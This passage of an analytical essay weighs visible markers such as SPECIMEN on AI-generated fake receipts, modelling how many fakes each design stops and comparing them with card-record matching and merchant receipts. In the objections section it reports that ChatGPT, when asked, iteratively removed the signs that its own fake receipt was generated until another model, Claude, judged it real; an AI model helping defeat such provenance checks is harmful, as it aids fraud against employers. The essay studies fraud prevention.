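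The bank says inspectors spot such notes immediately, yet people had already used every one of them as payment. The figures exclude notes that cashiers refused, so we can't tell from them how often the printed warning works. But a warning in plain words can clearly fail when the recipient is in a hurry and has no particular reason to read it. A manager approving 40 lunch receipts is in a similar position, which is a good reason to prefer a large word across the amount to a small one elsewhere.

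### A calculation for 1,000 fake receipts

Four shares determine how many generated fakes a marker stops:

$$S=g\times k\times p\times n$$

Here *g* is the share of fakes made with generators that apply the marker, and *k* is the share of those fakers who keep using such a generator instead of switching to another tool. Of the receipts they make, *p* is the share that still has the marker on arrival, and *n* is the share of those where a person or software notices it. If an employee sees SPECIMEN on her fake receipt and gives up, it also counts as stopped, with its marker present and noticed.

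The table applies the formula to 1,000 people who set out to fake a receipt with AI. All the percentages are assumptions. The "word" is SPECIMEN, written across the whole receipt.

| Share | Metadata | Corner logo | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator applies the signal (*g*) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Faker keeps using it (*k*) | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Signal present on arrival (*p*) | 30% | 50% | 80% |
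| Signal noticed (*n*) | 50% | 40% | 90% |
| Fakes stopped, of 1,000 | 114 | 128 | 346 |

Few users know metadata is there, so hardly anyone would switch tools because of it, but ordinary handling often destroys it. The 30% comes from the earlier example, in which three of 10 fakes kept their metadata. A logo is easy to crop out, and it would not stop an automatic approval or alert a manager unfamiliar with it. More people switch tools to avoid the word, but those who stay have trouble removing it. The last row uses 90% as the assumption, rather than 100%, because of the banknotes.

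In the design that uses the word, 800 of the 1,000 people start with a generator that applies it, and 480 of them keep using that generator. The word is still on 384 of their receipts, and someone notices it on 346. The other 654 fakes get through this check, so even the best of the three designs misses more fakes than it catches.

The next table raises one share at a time to 100% and leaves the others as they were.

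| Share raised to 100% | Metadata | Corner logo | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 128 | 346 |
| Generator applies the signal | 143 | 160 | 432 |
| Faker keeps using it | 120 | 160 | 576 |
| Signal present on arrival | 380 | 256 | 432 |
| Signal noticed | 228 | 320 | 384 |

Metadata would improve most if it survived screenshots and uploads, and a logo if it included words that people and software understand. The word label would improve most if people couldn't easily find another tool. If only 20% of people kept using a marked generator, the word label would stop 115 fakes, almost exactly as many as metadata would.

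Fakers' willingness to switch generators depends on how many companies apply the marker. If only one company, whose generator makes half of the fakes, applied it and 70% of those fakers moved to a competitor, the marker would stop 108 fakes. If generators responsible for 90% of the fakes applied it and only 20% of their users found an alternative, it would stop 518. A company therefore has a fair reason not to go first, and a common rule would be more valuable than the same promise from one company.

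The strongest alternative to a visible word is an invisible watermark. If the watermark survived on 80% of receipts, half of all employers checked for it, and the other shares were the same as for metadata, it would stop 304 fakes without spoiling anyone's picture. But OpenAI doesn't give commercial fraud prevention higher limits on its checking service, and if employers checked only 5% of receipts, the watermark would stop 30. Opening the service to expense firms might therefore achieve nearly as much as a visible word, at least until forgers learned about it.

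### The effect on each kind of fake

The receipts that people posted in March and April 2025 had no known victims, so a marker would have prevented no known fraud, but it would have changed what millions of people saw. Das's steakhouse receipt with SPECIMEN across it would still have shown how well ChatGPT could spell, but not that anyone could get a usable fake by typing three sentences. Some later forgers may have learned the method from such posts, but nobody knows how many, and they could also have learned it from posts about a competitor's generator.

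Emburse's US survey gives a rough mix of motives for fakes in real expense claims. Applied to 1,000 fakes, it would mean 475 invented purchases, 375 raised amounts and 150 replacements for lost receipts. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions about the word, but the share of people who keep using a generator that marks its output now varies by motive.

| Kind of fake | Number | Keep using the generator (assumed) | Stopped |
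|---|---|---|---|
| Invented purchase | 475 | 60% | 164 |
| Raised amount | 375 | 20% | 43 |
| Replaced lost receipt | 150 | 80% | 69 |
| All | 1,000 | – | 276 |

A visible marker would help most with invented purchases, because the employee has no photo to start from, and even a little extra work may deter her from faking a receipt for a $32 lunch. But software often approves small claims automatically, so if she submits a marked receipt anyway, the marker helps only if the software detects it, or can't read the total and sends the claim to a person.

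People who raise the amount on a receipt can easily use an ordinary photo editor instead, so the table is based on the assumption that only 20% of them would keep using the generator. A visible word would have spoiled ChatGPT's version of Chenol's Hippopotamus receipt, but he could have made the same change with another tool. A marker on generated images would have made no difference in the Norwegian army case, because the forger edited genuine travel papers.

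A visible marker would show that an employee's replacement for a lost taxi receipt was a reconstruction. Stopping the 69 fakes in this group saves the employer nothing if the amounts are right. But AppZen's chief executive believes employees often start by replacing lost receipts, so stopping these fakes may prevent later ones. If the employer refuses all reconstructions, though, an honest employee who loses a receipt has to pay for the taxi herself.

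A word across the portrait and number of a fake identity card would alert a hotel receptionist who only glances at a photo of it. Chadha's PAN card had Google's logo in the corner, where he could have cropped it off. Neither marker would help a bank that reads the passport chip or looks up the number. Serious buyers of fake documents would also quickly switch to tools that don't add markers, and OnlyFake probably worked mainly from templates. Refusing to make the card would inconvenience few honest users and leave no marked picture for a forger to clean up.

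### Removing a marker as evidence of intent

The calculation counts a removed marker as a failure, but the removal can still matter if the fake is discovered later. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance staff sponsored by the expense software company Brex, points out that employees can often describe expense fraud as an accident, since someone may submit the same dinner twice by mistake. The writer thinks "there is no excuse" for an AI-generated receipt.

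An employee who submits an unmarked fake receipt might say that she only asked ChatGPT to brighten a dark photo and didn't notice that it had changed the total, or that she thought a replacement for a lost receipt was acceptable. These explanations would be much harder to believe if ChatGPT had written SPECIMEN across the picture and she had removed it, because she would have known that the image wasn't supposed to serve as proof and taken an extra step to hide this from her employer.

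A missing corner logo is weaker evidence of tampering than missing words in the print, because many people crop a photo to the edges of the receipt before they upload it. Nobody removes a word from 27 lines of print by accident. Some counterfeiters leave similarly clear signs of tampering on banknotes. The Bundesbank's *More counterfeit money in circulation* describes notes on which someone had covered the "MovieMoney" label with an imitation signature.

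The employer couldn't tell by looking at a well-cleaned receipt that a visible word had been removed, but an invisible watermark could help. If a generator always put both on receipts, a picture with only the watermark would show that somebody had removed the word. It wouldn't show who, since the employee could have got the picture from someone else.

Knowing this might deter some people before they start, especially those who have never cheated and could tell themselves that an unmarked replacement was harmless. No experiment on receipts has measured this effect. The marked banknotes are a reason not to expect too much, because a clear label didn't stop people from spending them. Some of those people may not have noticed the label, but others presumably knew what they had.

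### Objections to visible markers

Determined fraudsters will remove the marker. OnlyCFO asked ChatGPT to find and fix whatever made its own fake receipt look generated, and to repeat this until it could no longer tell. Another AI model, Claude, then judged the receipt real. If ChatGPT drew the marker as part of the picture, the same instructions might remove it. A company would therefore have to add the marker with separate software after the model had finished, so that the user's instructions couldn't affect it. Someone could still remove it with another tool. But many of the people in AppZen's figures don't seem that determined, since half of the generated receipts were for $32 or less.

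Even if the large companies add markers, other tools will remain available. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can run models such as Qwen-Image 2.1 on their own computers, outside the account controls of a hosted service. Someone with the right skills could also disable a marker in such a model. The lack of a marker therefore would not prove that a receipt is genuine. Markers could still stop some casual fakes, because casual forgers tend to use the assistant they already have, though that could change if unmarked tools became just as familiar and convenient.

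Designers, film-makers and some teachers need unmarked images. A procedure like the one for passports could give them these after an identity check, but it would cost money and reduce their privacy somewhat. Limiting the marker to images that look like photos of paper receipts would leave a plumber's real invoice unmarked, though generators would sometimes misclassify images. An employee who asks for a genuine but crooked receipt to be straightened would get it back with SPECIMEN across it and would have to submit the original photo instead.

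These burdens fall on many people, and the documented benefit is small so far. In the calculation by motive, out of 1,000 fakes, the word stops 207 with invented or raised amounts. A reduction of that size in the $148,143 that AppZen found would be about $31,000, or less than $200 per company. The real benefit could be far larger because of the fakes AppZen missed, but nobody knows by how much.

Markers could also make people trust unmarked pictures too much. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, accept that visible labels may discourage careless or low-effort deception, but argue that the harms outweigh this benefit because labels stigmatize legitimate work and people may be less careful when they see no label. They also object that "AI-generated" does not show how much a person contributed or whether the content is true, and would prefer a short explanation of how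 someone used AI.

An experiment supports the worry about trust. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge social media posts with pictures. Some participants saw the words "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of generated pictures. Participants rejected false claims with generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they weren't. But those who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with generated ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

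A generated picture in a news post can illustrate a true story, so its origin is a poor guide to whether the story is true. A receipt, however, is supposed to be the merchant's record from the time of purchase. If a generator made it from scratch, it isn't that record, even when the purchase was real. Germani and Spitale's preference for an explanation suits an employee who lost a taxi receipt and has every reason to explain, but not one who invented a lunch.

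Visible markers could still lead people to trust unmarked receipts too much. Suppose a manager's own checks would expose 20% of AI-generated fakes. If a visible marker stopped 35% of them and she checked the rest as carefully as before, 48% would be stopped in total. If she relied on the marker alone, the total would fall to 35%, which is still more than 20%. But if her own checks would have exposed half of the fakes, relying on the marker alone would leave the employer worse off. It would also let through more template fakes and edited photos, which never had a marker.

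People may also stop noticing a marker that appears too often. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) cites earlier research in which people quickly got used to repeated warnings that looked alike, and treats AI labels as a similar case.

A logo could lose its effect if it appeared on thousands of photos that had been honestly brightened. The word SPECIMEN would be rare in expense claims, because honest employees have little reason to submit receipts marked with it. Labels do attract attention at first. Mitrevska, Donat and Butz (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at faces and found an early response to the labels, but none that distinguished generated faces from real ones. The study was small and used only faces, so it is weak evidence about whether a manager would still notice a label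 after checking dozens of receipts in a day.

### Checks that don't depend on the picture

An employer can avoid most of these problems by getting the evidence from someone other than the employee. Wu, Li and colleagues recommend letting a screenshot or formatted PDF start a payment request, but basing final approval on verified transaction records. How realistic the picture is and which tool produced it then matter much less.

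| Check | Invented purchase | Raised amount | Lost receipt | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECIMEN across generated receipts | Exposed if the word survives | Rarely exposed | Shown to be a reconstruction | Other tools add no marker |
| Card record sent by the card company | No matching payment | Shows the true amount | Confirms the payment | Doesn't cover cash |
| Digital receipt sent by the merchant | No receipt arrives | Shows the true amount and items | Nothing to lose | Merchants must take part |
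| Comparison with diaries and travel | Exposed if the employee was elsewhere | Not exposed | May support the claim | Takes time and proves little alone |

Card matching already exists in expense software. Suppose an employer required staff to use a company card for the kinds of purchase behind 60% of the 1,000 fakes. Of the 850 fakes with invented or raised amounts, 510 would conflict with the card records, compared with the 207 that the word stops. The records would also confirm 90 of the 150 purchases with lost receipts, so those employees wouldn't need replacement receipts. Some people would switch to expenses that the rule doesn't cover, such as taxis paid for in cash, just as some would switch generators.

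The record has to come directly from the card company. An employee who uploads her own bank statement may have edited that too, and the experienced loan reviewers in Ren and colleagues' study rarely noticed when two edited files disagreed. A genuine record doesn't prove that a dinner was for business, and it can become out of date. OnlyCFO describes employees who claim the cost of a flight, cancel it and keep the airline credit for a holiday.

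Digital receipts from merchants would add details that a card record may lack, such as the items on the bill. ICAEW reported in November 2025 that many companies were already testing receipts that merchants send through a secure connection, so the employee doesn't upload anything. To change one, an employee would have to interfere with the merchant's system or the connection. But a small café has little reason to join a scheme for the sake of its customers' employers, and a company can't refuse every receipt from a café that hasn't joined.

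For large invoices, a call or message to a known contact is worth the extra time. OnlyCFO describes a supposed bookkeeping firm that sent a company new bank details for a supplier, with a convincing bank letter, a forged email history and a phone number for verification. The company's accounts team wrote to an address at the supplier that it already trusted, and the attempt failed. Fraudsters this careful would also have removed any marker from the letter.

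Employers won't call the restaurant to check every $32 lunch, and cash purchases leave no card record. For these claims, the receipt image may be the only evidence an employer has, so a visible marker could make the most difference.
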